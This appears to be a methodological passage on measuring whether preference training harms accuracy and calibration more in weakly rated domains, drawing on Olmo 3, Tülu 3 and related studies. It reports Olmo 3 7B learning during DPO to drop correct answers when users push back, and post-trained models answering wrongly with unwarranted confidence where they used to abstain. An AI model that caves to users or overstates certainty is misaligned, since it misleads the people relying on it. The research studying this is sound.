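The most direct measure is how often raters correctly answer questions with known answers, under the time limit, instructions and tools of the real rating job. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, did something close to this for two tasks. Participants hired through the data-labeling company Surge AI answered 100 questions from MMLU or 100 from QuALITY, a test about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

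| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people without help | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Individuals with a chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with a chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Confident answers counted for more in the votes. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the one for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit.

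For people working without help, MMLU ranks above QuALITY by 8.6 points. With so few questions and participants, the standard error of that gap is between 3.5 and 7 points, depending on how often the four people missed the same questions. The researchers also excluded the best of the five participants in each group, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, because they wanted to study people who lacked the relevant skills. Including these top scorers would raise the averages to 62.6% and 56.7% and reduce the gap to 5.9 points.

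With a chatbot, the order reverses, and QuALITY scores slightly above MMLU for individuals and 8 points above it for the vote. Whether a domain is weakly rated therefore depends on the raters' working conditions as well as the subject, and an evaluator needs to know whether the raters had a search engine or a chatbot. A 2022 ranking based on people working alone may be a poor guide to raters who now have a much better assistant.

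Answering a multiple-choice question also differs from comparing two answers. Suppose a person who scores 57.2% on four-choice questions knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random. That person knows about 43% of the answers and, when shown one right and one wrong answer, would prefer the right one 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 66% for QuALITY. The two estimates are only 6 points apart, and raters would usually prefer the right answer on both tasks. But the calculation assumes that raters who don't know the answer pick at random. They may do worse than chance if the wrong answer is longer or sounds more confident. A better test would show raters pairs of answers written by the model under study, with exactly one right answer in each pair.

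Agreement between raters is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no answer key, but raters can agree on a wrong answer. If two raters each prefer the right answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Raters who are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, and so do raters who are right 20% of the time. Shared errors, such as a common misconception or a preference for long answers, increase agreement without making anyone more accurate. In the chatbot condition of Bowman and colleagues' study, the group reached its highest confidence level on 84 MMLU questions and was wrong on 19% of them.

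Low agreement between raters is more informative in subjects with one clearly right answer, because when raters disagree, at least one must be wrong. In subjects such as writing, low agreement may only mean that tastes differ.

Another approach is to compare experts with non-experts. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that specialists can answer them and skilled outsiders struggle even with web access. In the table above, the gap between experts and unassisted individuals is 33 points on MMLU and 45 on QuALITY. A large gap suggests that ordinary raters will miss errors, but it is irrelevant if the developer hired specialists. A small gap can also mislead, because it appears both when the questions are easy for everyone and when experts do badly too.

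A fourth measure is the accuracy of a reward model. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 test how often a reward model scores a good answer above worse ones, with separate results for areas such as factuality and mathematics. If the developer has released the reward model used in the training run, its accuracy reflects what the language model was rewarded for. But that accuracy combines the raters' mistakes with the reward model's own. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so it may be weak in the same subjects as the model under study. Ranking domains by its accuracy could then amount to ranking them by base accuracy, with the ceiling effects described in the previous section. Models trained with DPO have no separate reward model to test.

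Of these measures, accuracy on actual pairs of answers best matches the definition of a weakly rated domain, and the others are more useful as checks on that accuracy. If the measures disagree about a domain, the evaluator can put it in a middle group and leave it out of the main test.

### Fixing the ranking in advance

Once the results are known, an evaluator can describe most subjects as either weakly or strongly rated. For example, they could explain a rise in error on history questions by saying that raters rarely check dates, or a fall by saying that anyone can look up the answers.

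Suppose raters have no effect, but the change in error still varies across ten domains with a standard deviation of 6 points. An evaluator who looks at the results and then labels the five worst domains weakly rated will find a D of about 9 points on average. Trying several reasonable measures has a milder version of the same effect. If four measures gave unrelated rankings and the evaluator tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19%.

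Using the model's own training as evidence of rater quality is a less obvious form of the same mistake. An evaluator with checkpoints from before and after DPO can calculate whether that stage made right answers more or less likely relative to wrong ones. Kou and colleagues used this kind of calculation to see which of two replies each stage favored. The calculation measures an outcome well, but ranking domains by it would sort them by the change that D is meant to explain.

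The same study is a good example of registering a plan. Before their main runs, Kou and colleagues sorted varieties of English into tiers by prestige, based on earlier studies of people's attitudes, with British English at the top and varieties such as African American English at the bottom. They predicted that the preference stage would widen the gap between the tiers in how closely replies matched the user, but reported that it did not. Their planned statistical model of the training updates found a tier effect in the expected direction in nine of ten lineages, but the effect was clearly different from zero in only two. A test they added later was positive in all ten. Because the plan was on record, readers can see which test was added later and give it less weight.

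A plan for D should specify the domains, the measure of rater quality and its cutoff, the checkpoints, and the scale for the main result. The evaluator should collect the rater data before scoring the models.

### Who did the rating

A ranking of the domains is useful only if it describes the raters who supplied the preference data. In the pipelines with the best stage checkpoints, the raters were mostly language models, or there were no raters.

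For Tülu 3, a pool of 22 models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them, according to the RLHF Book's slides *from research to practice*. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the make-up of the Olmo 3 Instruct data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In the table, "larger model preferred" means the developers always took the preferred answer from one model and the rejected answer from a weaker one.

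| Preference data | Number of pairs | What decided the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, single-turn | 125,000 | Larger model preferred (Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, single-turn | 125,000 | GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 open models |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, multi-turn | 10,000 | Stronger model preferred (Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B, or GPT-4o over GPT-3.5) |
| Olmo 3 Think | 200,000 | Larger model preferred (Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B) |

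SmolLM3's method for reasoning data is not unique. Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Olmo 3, writes in the newsletter post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* that the team settled on a very similar one.

Even the judged pairs in Olmo 3 are a skewed sample of the judge's opinions. When Ettinger and colleagues only switched to a newer judge and better models for writing the answers, the results were no better than with their old data. They suspected that the answers had become too similar in quality, so they included answers from weak models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Pairs like these are easy to judge, so the judge probably made fewer mistakes on them than it would have between two good answers.

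How developers build the pairs can also change which domains improve. Training a development version of Olmo 3 7B only on "larger model preferred" pairs raised its MATH score by 13.6 points and lowered its score on IFEval, another test of following instructions, by 4.6. Training it only on the judged pairs raised MATH by 7.1 points and lowered IFEval by 0.9. A difference between domains can therefore come from how the pairs were built, even if no answer was misjudged.

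Blank and colleagues found a case of this kind in Olmo 3 7B, which became much more likely during DPO to give up a correct answer when a user objected. Preference pairs that nobody had judged contributed more to this change than judged pairs did, and the researchers found no examples of the behavior in the data. Comparing only the base and final models would not have distinguished this from the effect of raters, and even comparing stage checkpoints shows only that the change happened during preference training.

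Different domains within one dataset can also have different raters. For their chat model, Li and colleagues had a reward model score the writing samples, had people construct and label the instruction-following pairs, and used the model's own refusals as the preferred answers to unsafe requests. They did not target factual knowledge during DPO, and the chat model's knowledge score fell slightly, from 2.22 to 2.12 out of 3 on their own small test. If the decline is real, raters probably did not cause it by misjudging factual answers.

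An advantage of open data is that an evaluator can read the pairs and measure rating errors directly instead of estimating them from a separate experiment. In each domain, the evaluator checks both answers against a key, keeps the pairs with exactly one right answer, and counts how often the wrong one was preferred. If the wrong answer was preferred in 40 of 400 such mathematics pairs, the error rate is 10%. If it was preferred in 90 of 300 history pairs, the rate is 30%. These rates can replace the weak/strong label in the regression. They cover only questions with checkable answers, and they leave out pairs in which both answers are wrong, from which the model also learns. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, points out that the preferred answer is often just the better of the options shown.

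No comparable resource exists for human raters. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected them. The largest recent human datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. One reason is cost. Lambert puts a small contract of about six weeks at roughly $500,000. Another reason is that the default terms of such contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the results.

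The models that are easiest to study may therefore provide little evidence about human raters. A positive D in Tülu 3 would be evidence about GPT-4o if the domains were ranked by GPT-4o's accuracy. It would be hard to interpret if they were ranked by crowdworkers' accuracy, because no crowdworkers chose between the answers. The two rankings may be similar, since some subjects are difficult for both people and models, but the evaluator would have to show that they are. Closed models trained on human ratings usually come without a base model, stage checkpoints or preference data.

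### Domains trained with RLVR

Improvement from RLVR in mathematics and code doesn't show how well raters judge those domains, so it isn't a reason to put them in the strongly rated group. A crowdworker might be unable to follow a proof that a program can score correctly by its final line. Even the preference data may involve no human judgment, because developers can build mathematics pairs automatically from a correct and an incorrect solution.

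The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct shows how much this can matter. For illustration only, the next table treats MATH as the strongly rated domain and PopQA, a test of fact recall, as the weakly rated one.

| Stage | Change in MATH accuracy | Change in PopQA accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | +12.2 | +4.8 | +7.4 |
| DPO to final model | +6.8 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| SFT to final model | +19.0 | +1.3 | +17.7 |

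More than half of the total D of 17.7 points came after preference training ended. D is also positive in log-odds of error, at 0.55 for the DPO stage and 1.51 overall. Attributing the whole difference to raters would include the effect of a program that checks mathematics. The 7.4 points from the DPO stage are a better starting point for estimating the raters' effect, though about half of the preference pairs used in that stage had no judge.

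Ending the comparison at the DPO checkpoint excludes the effect of RLVR, which comes later. If only the final model is available, the evaluator should group mathematics, code and other program-checked tasks separately and look for strongly rated domains among the rest. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, a Qwen 3 model scored general chat, sometimes against a reference answer. That model is also a rater, so the ranking should account for its accuracy on those subjects.

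Olmo 3 also includes models that can help isolate the effect of RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models, called RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT or preference training. The versions for mathematics, code and precise instructions used only automatic checks. If their error falls more in the domains where rating is supposedly strong than in the others, the same pattern in the ordinary model is not evidence of poor rating. But the size of the effect may differ, because SFT and preference training have already changed the ordinary model before RLVR begins.

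## Measuring changes in accuracy

The concern that preference training can reduce accuracy goes back to OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. RLHF lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". They reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. But a lower score doesn't always mean the model is less accurate, because the prompt or the scoring may suit one model better than the other. If that mismatch is larger in some domains than in others, it also changes D.

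### Putting both models on equal terms

No single prompt format is neutral between a base model and a post-trained one. The post-trained model has learned from conversations in a chat template, a fixed format that uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The base model may have seen few or none of these markers. Leaving them out gives the post-trained model unfamiliar input, and including them may do the same to the base model.

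Worked examples in the prompt help the two models in different ways. After eight solved problems, a base model can continue the pattern by solving the ninth and writing the answer in the same format. Given the question alone, it may generate more questions instead. A post-trained model usually answers the question even without examples, but it may write the answer in a format that the scorer misses.

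The evaluator should therefore run each model with four prompts, with or without the chat template and with or without worked examples. For the main result, the evaluator can use the prompt on which each model was most accurate in a separate set of questions, and keep the other combinations as checks. If D is positive under one prompt and negative under another, the data do not support a conclusion about raters.

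Developers' own reports rarely give scores that can be used to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Lambert and colleagues used the chat template on every Tülu 3 test except DROP, and usually presented each worked example as a separate turn of the conversation. That format is sensible for comparing assistants but odd for a base model. Ettinger and colleagues built a separate set of tests for developing the Olmo 3 base models, because small models often score no better than chance on ordinary tests. The difference between scores on the two sets would reflect changes in both the model and the test, so an evaluator who wants to use the base model as a baseline has to run it again. Format can have a large effect on scores. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which correcting the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did.

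The scorer also has to find the answer in the text. On GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues take the last number in the reply. This works if the model stops after answering, but a base model may go on to invent and solve another problem, and the last number then belongs to the wrong question. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to extract the first final answer from each base model's text and ignore everything after it. A simpler precaution is to cut off both models' replies wherever a new question begins.

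Strict rules for extracting answers can lower a model's score by many points. On MATH, models often ignored the format of the examples, so Lambert and colleagues looked for the answer in three different places. This raised some scores by up to 10 points compared with accepting only one format. They also attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to formatting failures or repetitive errors. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, for example, scored 34.2 on DROP, while the other models of about that size scored between 68.8 and 77.2. A gap that large is probably due more to format than to reading comprehension.

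Even when the scorer finds the answer, whether it counts as matching the key can depend on the grading program. Munjal and colleagues graded answers to Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a standard grader and with a program called Math-Verify. The post-trained Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with the standard grader, but the difference was 0.8 points with Math-Verify. On a harder set of altered problems, the same post-trained model scored 39.8 with one grader and 68.1 with the other.

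The researchers checked answers by hand and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a different typesetting command from the one in the key. Both programs rejected "C" where the key had "(C)". An evaluator can look for such errors by reading a separate sample of the answers marked wrong for each model and domain. If the grader wrongly rejects the post-trained model's answers mainly in mathematics, and mathematics is a strongly rated domain, D will be too low.

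### Answer probabilities and written answers

On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can avoid extraction by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Both models then answer every question. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, use a related method to test what models know about the US population, with questions such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. They can read the probabilities of the permitted answers directly if a model's weights are public, or repeat the question many times and count the replies if the model is closed.

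The option letters' probabilities are a good guide to what a model would write only if it tends to begin its reply with one of those letters. A post-trained model may instead begin with a phrase such as "Based on the information given". If the letters together receive 90% of the base model's probability but only 10% of the post-trained model's, the evaluator is comparing the base model's usual reply with a rare reply from the post-trained model. It helps to record this total for each model and domain.

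Reading probabilities immediately after the question also leaves the model no room to reason in writing. Lambert and colleagues found that models did better on MMLU when the prompt asked them to summarize their reasoning before answering than in the usual multiple-choice format with five examples. Measuring only the first word of the answer may therefore miss part of what post-training improves.

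Using both methods can help locate a change. If D is positive for written answers but close to zero for probabilities, the post-trained model may still favor the right option when it answers immediately, and the added error may come from its reasoning or wording. If D is positive for both, training more likely changed which answer the model favors. The chat template can also affect a model's confidence, so the evaluator should save the probabilities as well as the chosen options.

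### Handling unusable answers

Some replies will contain no answer that the scorer can use, however carefully the evaluator writes the prompt. The model may run out of space, repeat itself or answer a different question. Suppose a base model gives usable answers to 80% of the questions and gets 70% of those right, which is 56% of all questions. The evaluator can't tell how it would have done on the other 20%, so its accuracy lies between 56%, if it would have missed them all, and 76%, if it would have got them all right.

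The range differs between domains if one has more unusable answers. In the following example, the base model gets 70% of its usable answers right in both groups, and the post-trained model always gives a usable answer.

| | Weakly rated | Strongly rated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, share of usable answers | 80% | 95% |
| Base model, possible accuracy | 56% to 76% | 66.5% to 71.5% |
| Post-trained model, accuracy | 72% | 80% |
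| Change in accuracy | −4 to +16 points | +8.5 to +13.5 points |

When the unusable answers are dropped, accuracy appears to rise by 2 points in the weakly rated domains and by 10 in the strongly rated ones, so D is +8 points. When they are counted as wrong, the gains are 16 and 13.5 points, and D is −2.5. Both treatments are common, and here they lead to opposite conclusions. Without any assumption about the unusable answers, D could be anywhere from −7.5 to +17.5 points. This 25-point range equals the sum of the unusable shares for both models in both groups.

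Questions that produce unusable replies are often harder, so the evaluator might narrow the range with the mild assumption that the model would have got at most 70% of them right, which is its accuracy on the rest. The base model's accuracy is then between 56% and 70% in the weakly rated domains and between 66.5% and 70% in the strongly rated ones. D still ranges from −6 to +11.5 points.

Getting more usable answers narrows the range for D much more. If better prompts and extraction raised the usable shares to 97% and 99%, with 70% of those answers still right, D would lie between +5.6 and +9.6 points without any assumption about the missing answers. This range doesn't include sampling error, which would widen it.

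A single run can hide a model's unreliability. *Beyond accuracy* describes a test of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, with three runs of each. Several models made no mistakes when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. Their accuracy on completed tasks was therefore close to 100%, even though they were too unreliable to use.

Refusals and replies such as "I don't know" are part of the model's behavior, not scoring errors. Post-training may turn these abstentions into wrong answers without changing accuracy, so the evaluator should report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

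For example, suppose a model starts with 40% right answers, 40% abstentions and 20% wrong answers in the weakly rated domains, and post-training changes these to 50%, 5% and 45%. In the strongly rated domains, post-training changes the shares from 60%, 20% and 20% to 70%, 5% and 25%. Accuracy rises by 10 points in both groups, so D is zero if abstentions count as errors. If only wrong answers count, errors increase by 25 points in the weakly rated domains and by 5 in the strongly rated ones, so D is +20. The first D is based on how often the user fails to get a right answer, and the second on how often the user gets a wrong one. The evaluator should decide beforehand which is the main result.

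### Comparing eight pairs of models on mathematics and medicine

The January 2026 study by Munjal and colleagues illustrates how strongly the prompt can affect such a comparison. They tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from Qwen3 0.6B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The models attempted 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as doses and risk scores, from MedCalc. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts gave the right answer, a measure called pass@20.

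The table shows how many points the post-trained model gained or lost relative to its base model. D uses MedCalc as the weakly rated domain and GSM8K as the strongly rated one. These labels are only for illustration, since the study did not measure raters.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, 8 examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, 1 example | D, no examples | D, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
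| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.66 | +2.57 | −12.32 | +4.97 | +10.66 | −2.40 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −14.48 | −3.18 | −22.63 | −1.05 | +8.15 | −2.13 |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.15 | +7.35 | −33.14 | −11.85 | +38.29 | +19.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | −29.72 | +3.11 | +4.78 | −4.59 | −34.50 | +7.70 |
| Qwen3 14B | −30.70 | +1.21 | −9.94 | −2.86 | −20.76 | +4.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | −32.67 | −3.86 | −6.78 | −19.10 | −25.89 | +15.24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −26.69 | −1.29 | +2.82 | −4.20 | −29.51 | +2.91 |
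| Kimi K2 | −31.23 | −2.05 | −6.11 | −14.61 | −25.12 | +12.56 |

Without examples, seven of the eight post-trained models did worse than their base models on GSM8K. With eight examples, the three Qwen3 models among those seven did better than their base models, and the losses of the other four shrank to less than 4 points. MedCalc showed the opposite pattern for Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek V3.1, whose post-trained versions did better than their base models without an example and worse with one.

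D changes sign between tests with and without examples for every model except Llama 3 3B. Testing Kimi K2 only without examples would suggest that post-training did far more harm in mathematics than in medicine, while testing it with examples would suggest more harm in medicine.

The large losses on GSM8K probably don't reflect lost mathematical ability. The post-trained Kimi K2 solved 67.6% of the problems without examples and 95.8% with them, so it could evidently solve most of the ones it had missed. Five very different post-trained models, from SmolLM3 to Kimi K2, all scored between 67% and 72% without examples. A shared problem with the prompt or the scoring would explain this more easily than five similar losses of skill. The post-trained models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while the base models could write freely. Munjal and colleagues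 repaired malformed JSON automatically but do not report how many answers remained unusable.

Small changes in prompt wording also affected scores. On MedCalc without examples, the post-trained Kimi K2 scored 38.0 when asked for the answer directly and 70.1 when also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The base model scored 76.2 with both prompts. All eight base models have identical scores for the two prompts in every category, so the researchers may have run each base model only once.

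The two versions also made their 20 attempts differently. Each base model began each attempt with a different word and then always chose the most likely continuation. The post-trained models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so their attempts were probably almost identical. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 20 independent attempts will solve it at least once 99.9% of the time, while 20 copies of one attempt will solve it only 30% of the time. The base models' attempts were not fully independent, but their greater variety gave the base models a clear advantage.

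That advantage may also vary by domain, which matters more for D. Many medical risk scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can include the right one by luck. This might partly explain why Kimi K2's base model, tested on MedCalc without examples, led by 28.3 points on diagnosis scores and 13.3 on risk scores but trailed by 10.7 on laboratory calculations. An evaluator can avoid this problem by sampling both models in the same way and comparing their average accuracy over several attempts instead of their best attempt.

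Some of the numbers need checking because they repeat across models. SmolLM3 and Llama 3 3B have the same base scores on MedCalc without examples in six of seven categories. The base scores of Qwen3 0.6B with an example are identical to those of Qwen3 8B without one. Qwen3 14B, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 have no such repetitions. All four have a negative D without examples and a positive D with them, so the reversal doesn't depend on the doubtful rows.

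Munjal and colleagues do not say which part of post-training caused the differences, and they leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work. The positive values of D with examples are equally compatible with poor rating of medical answers and with post-training that included much more mathematics than clinical calculation.

### Mathematics and fact recall in Tülu 3

Comparing checkpoints from different stages of post-training avoids many of these difficulties, because the SFT and DPO models can both use the chat format and the same developers tested them in the same way. The next table uses the scores Lambert and colleagues published for three sizes of Tülu 3. MATH represents a strongly rated domain and PopQA represents a weakly rated one.

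| Parameters | MATH, SFT to DPO | PopQA, SFT to DPO | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.5 to 42.0 | 29.3 to 29.3 | +10.5 |
| 70 billion | 53.7 to 62.3 | 48.6 to 46.3 | +10.9 |
| 405 billion | 63.4 to 59.9 | 55.7 to 55.4 | −3.2 |

The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 8.6 points on MATH and fell by 2.3 on PopQA, so D, the difference between these changes, is +10.9 points. D is almost the same for the 8-billion-parameter model, and it is +7.4 points for Olmo 3.1 Instruct over the same stage. D is negative for the largest Tülu 3 model because its accuracy on MATH fell during DPO. All three signs stay the same when D is calculated in log-odds.

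The result also depends on which tests represent the two groups. When GSM8K replaces MATH, D is +8.1, +4.7 and +0.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, so it is no longer negative at 405 billion parameters.

Replacing PopQA with TruthfulQA makes a bigger difference. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, so it is an obvious candidate for a weakly rated domain. The 70-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score rose from 55.7 to 67.9 during DPO. With TruthfulQA as the weakly rated domain and MATH as the strongly rated one, D is −3.6 points instead of +10.9. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lambert and colleagues scored TruthfulQA from answer probabilities and PopQA from written answers. They have no TruthfulQA score for the 405-billion-parameter model, because the software they used at that size did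 not support scoring from answer probabilities.

PopQA and TruthfulQA may also differ in how easily GPT-4o, which judged the preference pairs, can spot errors. It may recognize a popular misconception more easily than a wrong date in the life of an obscure person. If so, only PopQA is weakly rated for this judge. This explanation is plausible, but it was formed after the result was known. Testing it would require GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs of answers from each domain, which the published scores don't include.

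The amount of training data does not obviously explain the difference between MATH and PopQA during DPO. The preference data contained about 35,000 mathematics prompts and 36,000 in the category Lambert and colleagues call knowledge recall. But the second category consists of general language tasks and questions about scientific papers and tables, which may have little to do with PopQA. The SFT data was much less balanced, with about 334,000 mathematics prompts and 105,000 for knowledge recall. Some of the difference during DPO could be a continuation of what the model learned in SFT.

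The developers' choices also affect these scores. They used MATH and PopQA to guide development, and they chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint by its results on MATH and IFEval. They did not look at scores on a second group of tests, including one on mathematics and one on graduate-level science, until development was over. Those scores would be a better basis for D.

Even a consistently positive D between mathematics and fact recall would not show that raters caused it. There are only two domains, nobody ranked them by the judge's accuracy, and starting from the SFT checkpoint leaves out the effects of earlier training. DPO may also be better at improving a procedure, such as checking a calculation, than at adding facts that the model never learned.

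### Human judgments of wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is closer to the full design in one respect, because it measured how well people judged the models' answers. The researchers tested GPT models from OpenAI, LLaMA models from Meta, and BLOOM, an open model built by a group of scientists. The tasks came from five domains, which were addition, anagrams, geography, science, and transforming information from one form into another. Most of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

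According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, newer models were much more likely than older ones to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. Their accuracy improved mainly on difficult tasks, so they still made mistakes on easy ones. The shift from avoidance to wrong answers does not change plain accuracy. Raters who prefer an attempt to a refusal may cause this shift, even if they never mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

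Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that the study's volunteers usually accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct. According to AlphaGalileo, they made these mistakes on tasks they recognized as difficult, even though they could reply that they were not sure.

People may still prefer right answers to wrong ones even when these rates sound high. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, judges each independently, and picks at random when both seem right or both seem wrong. The rater would prefer the right answer in 75% of pairs. If the rater accepted only 10% of wrong answers, the figure would be 90%. A separate acceptance rate for each domain would therefore be enough for a rough ranking, but a single range for all tasks is not.

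The volunteers are also a poor substitute for a model's actual raters. They judged single answers instead of pairs, and they had no part in training the models. One outside researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) points out that the volunteers were not experts in the subjects. Another considers anagrams, addition and geography especially hard for language models and doubts that many people use the models for these tasks.

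Comparing older models with newer ones can also mislead, because models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ in size and pretraining as well as in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for two post-trained Olmo models, both with 32 billion parameters. Olmo 2 Instruct scored 49.2 on MATH and 37.2 on PopQA, while Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2 and 30.9. Treating the older model as the "before" model gives a D of +53.3 points, but post-training may not explain all of that difference, because the two models have different pretraining data. Also, only the newer one reasons at length before it answers.

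Experts disagreed in 2024 about how well the results would hold for newer models. One researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain tried some of the study's prompts on OpenAI's o1-preview and saw a clear improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. AlphaGalileo reports that Zhou and colleagues found that o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed unexpectedly on easy tasks, abstained too rarely and were sensitive to wording. Both findings can be true, since a model may solve many more problems and still answer confidently when it fails.

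None of these studies ranks domains by the accuracy of a model's own raters and then compares how the model's accuracy changed in each, although a less well-known study may have done so. Zhou and colleagues had human judgments, but not from the model's raters. Lambert and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues had the preference data and checkpoints from the training stages, but did not rank the domains. Researchers could rank them fairly cheaply using open preference data and a model judge such as GPT-4o.

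## Measuring changes in calibration

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model favors, so it can stay the same while the model becomes much more certain of that answer. The added certainty can harm users, who are more likely to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident. Raters who reward a confident tone may cause this increase even if they never choose a wrong answer.

### Two measures of calibration

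The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each 10 percentage points wide, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives another 50 with 70% confidence and gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 90% in the first bin and 60% in the second, so its confidence is too high by 5 and 10 points. The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points.

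The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

For the same 100 answers, the Brier score is (45 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95² + 30 × 0.30² + 20 × 0.70²) ÷ 100 = 0.171. Lower is better for both measures.

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. In the example, reporting 75% confidence for every answer would give an ECE of zero but would no longer show which answers deserve more trust. The Brier score would detect this, rising to 0.188. But it also depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so correcting the two confidences to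 90% and 60% would lower it only from 0.171 to 0.165.

ECE also tends to be too high in small domains because it ignores the sign of each gap, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add up instead of canceling. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions that fall evenly into ten bins, with confidences from 50% to 95%, its ECE will be about 10 points on average, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 questions. This inflation is largest when a model is well calibrated, as base models often are, so the increase in ECE after post-training tends to understate the loss of calibration in small domains.

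Overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy, is a simpler outcome for the difference-in-differences. In the example, it is 82.5% − 75% = 7.5 points. Gaps due to chance cancel, and the sign shows whether the model is too confident or not confident enough. Real gaps in opposite directions also cancel, so the evaluator should report ECE as well.

### What counts as confidence

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to each option letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated by this measure on many tests when the prompt listed lettered options, but that calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Prompt format can therefore distort comparisons of calibration as well as accuracy.

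The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "very high". Stated confidence is closer to what users rely on, since they rarely see the model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues used a method between these two, called P(True). The prompt gives the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true, and the evaluator reads the probability the model assigns to "true".

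"Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so neither the option letters nor the probability of one exact sentence works well for free answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

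A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another, so the evaluator should use the same measure for the base and post-trained models.

### Early evidence on RLHF and instruction tuning

Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with RLHF and found them badly overconfident. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The temperature is a number that divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers before they become probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a confidence of 94% becomes 75%. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

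OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) also documented a loss of calibration after RLHF. Few developers report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. An evaluator will therefore usually have to measure both the base and post-trained models.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF by applying them in turn to Meta's LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more training made it worse still. Synthetic instructions from an OpenAI model worsened calibration more than instructions written by volunteers, perhaps because they were less varied. RLHF did not make calibration significantly worse after that.

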